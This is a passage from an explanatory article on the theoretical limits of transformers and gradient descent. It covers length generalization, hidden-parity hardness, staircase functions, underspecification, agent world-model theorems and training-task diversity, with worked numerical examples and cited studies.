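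There is also no general way to compute how long the training examples must be for a transformer to generalize to longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees all strings up to some length and fits them perfectly. It proves that even then, for programs equivalent to transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program.

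The proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, so that a program accepts some string only if its equation has a solution. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program behaves exactly like one whose equation has no solution on every string too short to encode that solution. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no method can always tell whether such an equation has a solution. If the numbers in the network keep a fixed precision both inside and outside attention, there is a string length sufficient to tell the programs apart, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program.

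These bounds concern the hardest programs of a given size, and individual tasks can be much easier. The same paper describes a 2021 experiment in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit numbers.

### How well do the theories predict real transformers?

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories, including TC0 and C-RASP, on 19 small tasks such as parity, matching brackets, looking up an item in a list and checking whether a path connects two points. Each theory predicted whether a task would be easy or hard, and the researchers ran three experiments.

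The first experiment used a four-layer transformer trained on each task, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and between 256 and 65,536 training examples. The second used 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with training inputs of size 8 to 32 and test inputs of size up to 256. In the third, five large pretrained models received a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off and inputs of size up to 128. Every training setup was run with five random seeds. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more, on a scale where 0% is guessing.

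The table shows how many outcomes two of the theories predicted correctly. The last row, calculated from the same results, shows the score for always predicting failure.

| Prediction | Trained on the task (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Failure on every task | 11 | 10 | 15 |

In all three experiments, using membership in TC0 to predict whether transformers would succeed was less accurate than always predicting failure. This test classed 17 tasks as easy and only the two path-finding tasks as hard. Transformers did fail to find paths, even on graphs with eight points, so all the test's errors were tasks it classed as easy but the models failed. These errors do not refute the theorems, because membership in TC0 only means that the theorems do not rule a task out. But most of the failures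 in these experiments were on tasks that the theorems allow.

Parity is the clearest case. Two layers of threshold gates can compute it, yet on eight-bit inputs the transformers tested got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, even when trained on 65,536 examples. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, so weights that compute parity may exist even though gradient descent doesn't find them.

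C-RASP predicted the trained transformers best, but it also erred in the other direction by classing a simple lookup task as hard. In this task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a token and returns what followed it. Small transformers learned to do this, and in 5 of the 27 combinations they could still do it on the longest inputs. C-RASP's counts cannot express attention that depends on a token's query. The theorem of Kraus and colleagues is therefore about a simplified transformer, and the evidence that real ones share its limits comes partly from experiments.

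### Long reasoning and tools

The TC0 limit applies to one pass, and current systems rarely solve hard problems in one pass. When Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved most of the task settings up to the largest size they tried. The exceptions were binary addition, one version of the list lookup, and bracket matching, where the answer format probably caused the failures. Tests at sizes up to 128 are weak evidence about lengths in the thousands, but the improvement over the one-pass results is large.

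Tools go further, because a model that can run code can write a short program to evaluate a formula with a million leaves, and the program will work at any depth. The program can also read the formula from a file, which makes the copying problem easier to avoid because the model doesn't have to reproduce the formula token by token. The hybrid systems on SLOG work on the same principle, but people wrote their engines in advance, while a model with a programming tool can write one for each problem.

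In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes how quickly expectations of AI changed. In 2022 he wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and suggested combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. He thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. By late 2026 AI models were finding proofs themselves, with software to check them.

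When a network can write correct programs and have them run, its fixed depth no longer determines which problems it can solve, because the programs can do work that its layers can't. It still has to work step by step wherever it reasons in text. An architecture that reused its layers as many times as a problem required would also avoid the fixed depth. In either case, gradient descent still has to find weights that use the extra computation correctly, and its failures on parity show that it can miss solutions that need only two layers of gates.

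## Which solutions can gradient descent not find?

Theorists use a task called hidden parity to study why gradient descent fails on parity. Each example is a random string of *n* bits, labeled 1 if an unknown set of *k* positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. Anyone who knows the set can do this by checking *k* bits.

Suppose the hidden set is positions 3, 17 and 41, and a learner guesses 3, 17 and 20. Positions 3 and 17 affect the guess and the label equally, so the two agree exactly when bits 20 and 41 are equal. The guess is therefore right on 50% of strings, the same score as a guess with three wrong positions. The score rises only when the whole set is right, so it cannot guide a learner that improves by small steps.

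With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 15 examples are in principle enough to identify the right set. With *k* = 10 there are about 10 billion sets, but about 34 examples would be enough. The difficulty therefore lies in working out the set from the examples.

### Averages and single examples

A learner that uses each example separately can find the set quickly, because every label is an equation. Take strings of three bits, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be 1 for positions in the set and 0 for the others. If we count 1 + 1 as 0, three examples might give

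- 110 with label 1: *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1
- 011 with label 1: *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1
- 111 with label 0: *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0

The first and third equations give *s*₃ = 1, and the others then give *s*₂ = 0 and *s*₁ = 1, so the hidden set is positions 1 and 3. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this method to show that parity is easy to learn from individual examples with correct labels. For 50 bits, slightly more than 50 examples usually suffice. The method fails if a small share of the labels is wrong, and cryptographers have based several schemes on the belief that no fast method exists in that case.

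A gradient is an average over a batch of examples, and averaging can destroy the information in individual examples. Michael Kearns's statistical query model (1998) describes learners with this limitation. They can query the average value of any function of an example and its label, but the answer may be off by a bounded amount.

Suppose the function's values lie between −1 and 1 and the answer can be off by 0.1. The squares of the function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of those correlations can reach 0.1. Each query therefore tests at most 100 sets, and the learner needs at least 196 queries for 19,600 sets and more than 100 million for 10 billion. The bound is usually stated without constant factors such as this 100. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives it as on the order of *n*ᵏ queries, which is 125,000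 for *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, and about 10¹⁷ for *k* = 10.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the gradient itself. They asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights changes when the hidden set changes. If there are *N* candidate functions and no two of them are correlated, as is true of parities, the variance of the gradient across the candidates is at most

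*G*² / *N*

where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. If the hidden set can be any subset of 50 positions, *N* is 2⁵⁰. The gradients for different sets then typically differ by at most about *G*/2²⁵, or 0.00000003 × *G*, which is close to the rounding error of a 32-bit number.

This bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. In the accompanying experiment, networks with one hidden layer were large enough to compute any parity of their inputs. Their accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance.

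### Progress behind a flat loss curve

Gradient descent does find small hidden sets. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with hidden sets of two, three or four bits. With at least one of the four step sizes tried, every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random trials. The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly.

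Two observations suggest that this is not blind luck. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that began with the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they used different random examples.

Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains a faint signal from the first step. They considered a unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its weights all start at 1, and its inputs are +1 or −1. For 51 inputs and a hidden set of two, their formula gives a slope of about 0.056 for the hidden inputs and 0.001 for the rest. For a hidden set of four, the slopes are about 0.001 and 0.00007. Gradient descent estimates these slopes by averaging over random examples, so the estimates have a sampling error. That error shrinks to the size of the hidden inputs' slope after about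 160 examples for the hidden set of two and about 380,000 for the hidden set of four.

A second network in the paper shows why the loss stays flat while the weights improve. It multiplies *k* weighted sums together, each over its own share of the inputs, which includes exactly one hidden input. Suppose *k* is 3, each share has 10,000 inputs, and all weights start at 1. If the gradients are exact, only the weights on the three hidden inputs change, and each grows at a rate equal to its own square. These weights reach 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999. The other 9,999 inputs in each share add up to a random total with a typical size of 100, which is larger than the hidden input's contribution until about time 0.99. The network therefore does little better than chance for about 99% of its training time, and solves the task almost immediately afterwards.

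A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training has failed, but the wait for the loss to fall grows so quickly with *k* that this is little help. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) brought gradient descent close to the best that an averaging learner can do, with a method that uses only the sign of each slope and ignores slopes below a threshold. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the method needs about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples, which is 2,500 for *n* = 50 and *k* = 3. For *k* = 10 it would need about 2 × 10¹⁵, more than 100 times the number of tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

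### Learning the simple parts first

The size of a rule matters less if training can learn it in pieces. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets on strings of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. One was the product of ten inputs, which is hidden parity in another notation. The other was the sum

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + … + *x*₁*x*₂⋯*x*₁₀

The same five-layer network, trained with the same settings, learned the sum almost perfectly and made no progress on the product, although the product is the last term of the sum.

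The shorter terms let the network build up to the ten-input product one input at a time. The first input correlates directly with the sum, so gradient descent can find it immediately. Once the network has learned *x*₁, it can find *x*₁*x*₂ by combining *x*₁ with each of the 29 other inputs. The next step has 28 candidates, and all ten steps together have 255, whereas searching for the ten-input product directly involves about 30 million. Measurements during training showed the network learning the terms in this order.

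A function has the staircase property if every term with two or more inputs contains another term of the function with exactly one input fewer. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn such functions if their coefficients are neither too small nor too large. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of terms and the limit on the coefficients. Their proof trains a special kind of network one layer at a time, so the evidence for ordinary training comes from the experiments. They also conjecture that networks of this general kind cannot learn a staircase function once its smaller terms are removed.

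Gradient descent can learn the final term when useful intermediate steps lead to it, as in the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL. Easier examples can sometimes supply missing steps. In reinforcement learning, rewarding only complete solutions can leave the same gap. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of three-bit parities that became learnable when the model received part of the answer.

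### How much depends on the starting weights?

The lower bounds apply to learners that receive only averages of limited accuracy. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can avoid these bounds if it uses one example at a time and starts from a specially built network. Some parts of the network serve as memory, and others carry out logical operations. The network is designed so that each gradient step records information about the current example by changing particular weights. The network then performs the next operation of a learning algorithm, such as one that solves the linear equations for parity. This form of gradient descent can therefore learn any function that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

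The designer of this network must build a learning algorithm into the starting weights, but does not need to know the hidden set. Gradient descent, the inner loop, only runs that algorithm. The theorem is therefore as much about the outer loop, in which the designer chooses the starting weights, as about gradient descent.

Abbe and Sandon also proved that if each step averages over all possible examples and adds a tiny amount of random noise, no starting network can learn a randomly chosen parity in a reasonable number of steps. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient relative to the batch size. With enough precision, training on large batches can match any learner that uses individual examples, because the last digits of the average still contain details of those examples.

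Ordinary training begins with random weights that favour no input position over another. Abbe and Sandon point out that this symmetry extends their negative result. If noisy, averaged training fails on a randomly chosen set of input positions from every start, it must also fail on a typical particular set from a random start, because renumbering the inputs does not change the distribution of the random weights. The limit therefore applies to averaged training from generic starting points.

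The initial weights can matter even when the set contains all *n* positions, where there is only one candidate and counting candidates gives no lower bound. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that a two-layer network learns this full parity efficiently if its first-layer weights start at random values of +1 or −1, but not if they start at random values from a bell curve. With weights of +1 and −1, a unit's weighted sum depends only on how many inputs match the signs of its weights, and that number determines the parity. With weights from a bell curve, the sum also depends on which inputs match. The network still learns if the ±1 weights are disturbed slightly, by about 1/*n*, but they expect a large enough disturbance to prevent learning.

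Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a related result, that networks with one hidden layer trained by slightly noisy gradient descent learn nothing useful about any fixed parity above some minimal size. These results make the transformers' failure on eight-bit parity less surprising, though none of the theorems covers transformers.

### Which natural tasks resemble parity?

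Networks learn many practical tasks well, so those tasks must have some structure that the worst cases lack. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* and rule out one explanation of the difference in a simplified model. The model combines its inputs in a tree and can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity. A common worry is that training gets stuck in a poor local minimum, a point from which every small step raises the loss. Furman and colleagues proved that, for any target their model can represent, there are no poor local minima among solutions with the smallest possible weights.

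For parity, the obstacle they found is a very flat region around a half-learned solution. With 50 inputs, the loss there falls no faster than about the 25th power of the distance moved, so a move of 0.1 would lower it by something like 10⁻²⁵. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the failures they observed to uninformative gradients rather than the shape of the loss landscape. The two explanations are compatible, because a gradient in such a flat region carries almost no information.

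Cryptography provides the clearest real tasks of this kind, because its designers try to make a nearly correct key useless. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) studies Learning with Errors, the problem behind recently standardised encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Each label is a weighted sum of random numbers with secret weights, reduced to its remainder after division by a fixed number, plus a small error. At the sizes used in practice, the bound on the variance of the gradient across secrets is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. This bound depends on the inputs, so attackers who first convert the examples into ones with smaller inputs may recover some signal.

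Outside cryptography, the evidence is thinner. Abbe and Sandon discuss graph connectivity and some arithmetic as other challenging functions. Barak and colleagues leave open whether language and programming tasks contain searches like parity. Predicting text as a whole is very different from parity, because a model that has learned spelling but not grammar predicts better than one that has learned neither. But a partial answer to one step within a larger task may still earn no credit, as with guessing a password.

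Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested whether a modern language model can get around the missing signal. They hid ten positions among 100, which allows about 17 trillion possible sets. A transformer with 75 million weights fitted all 100,000 training examples but scored only 50.7% on new strings. Models pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on 200 examples also stayed at chance, so a non-generic starting point does not automatically help.

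The researchers then gave 100 examples to GPT-5, let it run code, and asked it for up to five programs that might explain the labels. They kept the program that did best on 100 other examples, and it was right on every new string. The same model scored 50.4% without running code. Gradient descent had trained GPT-5 too, but on other data, and the model could use what it had learned about programming to search for the rule without any change to its weights. GPT-5 resembles Abbe and Sandon's special network in this respect, except that its useful procedures came from training instead of a designer.

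The same method found the rule for recognising 100-digit prime numbers, on which ordinary training reached about 60% accuracy. It scored 50.1%, about chance, when the label was the parity of a SHA-256 hash, a standard way of scrambling data. A short program can compute those labels, but the examples look random to anyone who does not already suspect SHA-256.

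## What can a fixed training distribution not teach?

The examples in a hidden-parity problem determine the answer, but gradient descent fails to find it. In other cases, gradient descent easily finds a rule that fits the examples, but the examples are not enough to show whether it is the right one.

Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, and in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The network could classify by the shape of the animal or by the ground. Both rules give the same answer for every training photograph, so they have the same loss. Only the network's inductive bias determines which one the network learns.

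A model with two weights shows how arbitrary that decision can be. Let *a* be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let *b* be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and the correct output is 1 for cows and −1 for camels. If every cow in the training data is on grass and every camel is on sand, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent changes them equally at every step, so both end at 0.5, and the output for a cow on sand is 0. If *b* is instead 3 for grass and −3 for sand, training ends at weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The output for a cow on sand is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which means "camel".

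Now suppose that one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. A million photographs contain about 100 of these, and they separate the two rules. With *b* back at 1 and −1, the loss is

0.9999 × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² + 0.0001 × (*w*₁ − *w*₂ − 1)²

Only *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0 make both terms zero, so the data now favour the animal's shape. But gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights about 10,000 times as fast as their difference, so both weights stay near 0.5 for a long time.

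If one photograph in 10,000 shows an exception, such as a cow on a beach, a set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and collecting more photographs solves the problem. If the source never produces exceptions, a million photographs will contain none either. Broad data help partly because a source such as the whole web happens to include cows on beaches and camels in zoos. With enough data from such a source, even rare cases appear often. For example, a pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about 15,000 times in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

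### Learning needs a preference

A learner needs an inductive bias to generalize beyond its training data. Suppose the inputs are three bits long, the labels are binary, and the training data include labels for six of the eight possible inputs. The other two inputs can be labeled in four ways, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a learner predicts for them, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one, so its average accuracy over the four cases is 50%, the same as random guessing.

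David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) generalises this: averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, no learning algorithm is better than another. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this may matter little in practice, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible functions. It measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of bits can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, so nearly all possible data are almost incompressible. Real data can usually be compressed much more. Neural networks also tend towards simple functions, as the experiments with random weights suggested, and a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data.

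A preference for simplicity explains why learning works so often, but it does not guarantee the right rule in a particular case. The average colour of the ground may well be a simpler feature than the shape of an animal, and then this preference favours the wrong rule.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this ambiguity affects practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on test data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions.

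The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. The model has two adjustable numbers, the rate *β* at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 per day when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10, but also when *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. The two pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well, yet by the standard formula about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*. Epidemiologists deal with this by adding other kinds of data, such as how long patients carry the virus.

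Another experiment in the paper used image classifiers. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and ran the last stage of its training 30 times with different random choices. The table shows the average accuracy on ordinary test images and on four harder sets, with the standard deviation across copies.

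| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread in ResNet-50's scores was about 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its scores on the altered ones. BiT's extra data and size improved its average everywhere, but its copies still differed, and the spread more than doubled on images with altered contrast.

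Other systems had the same problem. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. In another experiment, 100 models based on BERT, an early transformer language model, rated how similar two sentences were. They matched people's ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, but differed widely in how strongly they linked occupations with men or women. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

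D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong rule scores better in training. One skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, and they may have used information missing from the photograph, so ignoring the ink would have raised the loss. More examples from the same clinics would have strengthened the reliance on it. When a procedure is underspecified, a good rule fits the training data as well as a bad one, and changing the inductive bias or adding a few examples that separate the two can be enough to select the good rule.

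### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether excellent prediction on a large dataset removes the ambiguity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences, about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a simulated sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the model had to predict what came next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

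The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples, but after seeing 1% of the forces in our solar system, this model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which does not include distance.

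For comparison, the same program found Newton's law all five times when it was given forces predicted by a simple method, which had the true masses and positions and predicted each force from the most similar known cases. So the test could detect the law when a model's predictions followed it.

But the comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, because the gravitational force on the planet grows in proportion to its mass, and so does the force needed to accelerate it. The simulated orbits therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, and no learner could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the further training, which left only the effect of distance to predict. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass and again got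 a wrong law. These checks answer much of the objection, but the transformer had to learn the known forces through gradient steps, while the simple method received the masses directly.

Predicting the positions of planets doesn't require a concept of force. Kepler predicted them from the geometry of their orbits, decades before Newton explained those orbits. The training objective rewarded accurate positions, so any internal shortcut that produced them scored as well as Newton's law would have.

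The paper found something similar in the board game Othello. The trained models' top-ranked moves were nearly all legal. When the researchers trained one of the models to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The model had learned enough about the board for its task. What it learned was also useful for other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could then identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

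Language models that have read about Newton's law may still not apply it without a cue. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. A model that recognised the inverse-square law could have predicted the other forces from just one of the ten, but most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger ones have since replaced all three models.

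The designer can also build in assumptions that the data don't determine. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its structure did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

### What a general agent must have learned

The orbit model performed one task very well without learning the rule behind it. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that an agent must learn such rules to cope with a wide enough range of changes or goals.

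Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent still makes good decisions after its environment changes, anyone who sees its decisions under enough different changes can reconstruct a causal model of the environment. This model describes which things affect which and how strongly. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal, and slightly inaccurate if they are slightly worse.

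An agent's bets can reveal this knowledge. Suppose a valve is open 30% of the time when nobody touches it, and an agent bets on whether it is open after learning that there is a probability *q* that somebody has forced it open. The chance that it is open is *q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*), which reaches one half when *q* is 2/7, or about 0.29. A good agent switches its bet from closed to open at this point, so an observer who sees where it switches can calculate the 30%, even if the agent never states it.

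The theorem matters for fixed data because knowing which things occur together is usually not enough to determine which causes which. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, and therefore cannot cope with all the changes. A different architecture or a longer run helps only if it adds an assumption that, together with the data, determines the causal model.

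The theorem requires that the agent cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment and that its decisions not affect the environment, though the researchers expect that they can drop the second condition. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for an agent whose actions do affect its environment. Here the goals vary. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of success at every goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent sees the whole state and does not act at random.

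To find out what such an agent knows about a lever that opens a door 70% of the time, an observer can offer it a choice. It can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or for it to open more than *k* times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A good agent changes its choice when *k* is around 70. Richens and colleagues proved that this method recovers any such probability *p* with an error of at most

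√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate knowledge. But the theorem requires little knowledge of rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 tries, the bound for 101 steps allows an estimate of up to nearly six in 1,000. An agent that only pursues goals one step away need not have a world model.

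The researchers also tested the method on an agent in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments that the agent only partly observes. Randomising therefore does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although it makes the agent's choices a less accurate guide to that environment.

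In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the competence condition. They prove that for any fixed *δ* below 1, a suboptimal agent that acts only on the current state and does not randomise will fail the condition on some long enough goal. Small errors compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best to succeed at each step is about 63% less likely to complete 100 steps. Lu and colleagues therefore examine the agent's knowledge one transition at a time, for example what one action does in one state. With *n* = 100, *δ* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, their bound on the error is about 0.04, half that of Richens and colleagues. Their procedure compares the agent's implied estimate with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

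These theorems show what a general agent must know if one exists, and therefore what its training data and built-in assumptions must together determine. They don't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model of an environment in advance, an agent with goals that take many steps will have to keep learning as it acts.

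### How much variety is enough?

A developer who knows that data must be broad still does not know how broad. In the interview with Patel, Amodei also says that pretraining aimed for enough variety that the model would generalise to word combinations it had not seen, and never aimed to show it all of them. His account of the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 fits the example of the cows and camels, since web pages distinguish between many more rules than fiction does, but that step was not a controlled comparison.

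*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes a controlled experiment of this kind on a much simpler problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The answer for an input was the sum of its eight values, each multiplied by the corresponding hidden number, plus some random noise. A transformer received up to 16 solved examples of one task in its prompt and had to predict the next answer. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training from a handful to about a million, while keeping the total number of prompts at 128 million.

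If the only training tasks are "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", a model can succeed either by memorising those two tasks or by learning the general rule of estimating the hidden multiplier from the examples in the prompt. The two approaches give different answers when the prompt shows that 1 gives 3.1 and 2 gives 5.9, then asks about 3. A model that has memorised the tasks will pick the closer one, multiplying by 2, and answer 6. A model that has learned the general rule will estimate a multiplier of about 3 and answer about 9.

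With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks rose, it moved towards the general rule, and by 32,768 it did about as well on new tasks as the best possible method. Training on more prompts from the same tasks made it worse at new tasks when the number of training tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and better when the number was above it.

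This result is surprising because memorising gives the lowest training loss at any finite number of tasks. Above the threshold, gradient descent still found the general rule, so its inductive bias outweighed the slightly lower loss from memorising. The threshold depended on the architecture and the training settings. A smaller transformer switched to the general rule between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it could memorise less. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold too, but made the predictions worse.

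The number of training tasks needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden numbers, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 hidden numbers to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The variety of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of hidden numbers, so the training tasks covered a rapidly shrinking share of it. A fixed distribution can therefore teach a rule that works far beyond its own examples, although in this experiment every new task had the same form as the training tasks and differed only in its hidden numbers.

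*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unsigned draft essay based on evidence from 2024, argues that language models have uneven abilities because their training data are uneven, and that neither greater scale nor RL can fix this. Its author, who joined OpenAI in 2020, regards in-context learning as quick pattern-matching on past experience. For example, the essay claims that a model trained only on ten-token documents will not generalise to documents of 10,000 tokens.

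Amodei would agree that abilities depend on the training data. He disagrees with the essay about whether enough variety in that data can produce abilities it does not contain. In the regression experiment, in-context learning depended heavily on which tasks the model had seen, which supports part of the essay's argument. But above the threshold the model solved tasks that were absent from training, which contradicts the essay's stronger claim that such learning can only match past experience. The essay's example of GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam but lost at tic-tac-toe, also comes from a much older generation of models.

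The threshold in regression is easy to locate because the researchers chose the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. Developers therefore cannot tell from the training text whether it is varied enough for a language model to learn a particular skill in its general form, so they have to test the trained model on cases unlike those in the text.

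## How general are the systems of 2026?

Tests of finished models are the most direct evidence of whether the usual recipe produces broad abilities. But good results support a conclusion about fixed architectures and training data only if both stayed fixed while the models improved.

### How much has the transformer changed?

The transformer of 2017 was a translation system, with six layers that processed a sentence and six that generated its translation. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, and each still consists of attention followed by a small network. The main changes between the two models reduced the amount of computation these operations need.

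Attention uses several heads in parallel. For every earlier token, a head stores a key and a value. It compares the key with a query from the current token and passes on the value in proportion to the match. In the 2017 design, each head has its own keys and values. Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models describes 128 heads that share eight sets of keys and values. Each set takes 256 numbers per token in each layer, so a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 33 billion stored numbers. A separate set for every head would require about 528 billion, which is more than the number of weights in the model.

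The other large change is the mixture of experts. A layer of the 2017 transformer applies the same small network to every token. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one more network that every token uses. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and uses the eight that score highest. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

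Neither change removes the limit on what a single pass can compute, because the number of layers stays fixed. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can easily pick the eight highest of 256 scores, so a mixture-of-experts transformer stays inside TC0.

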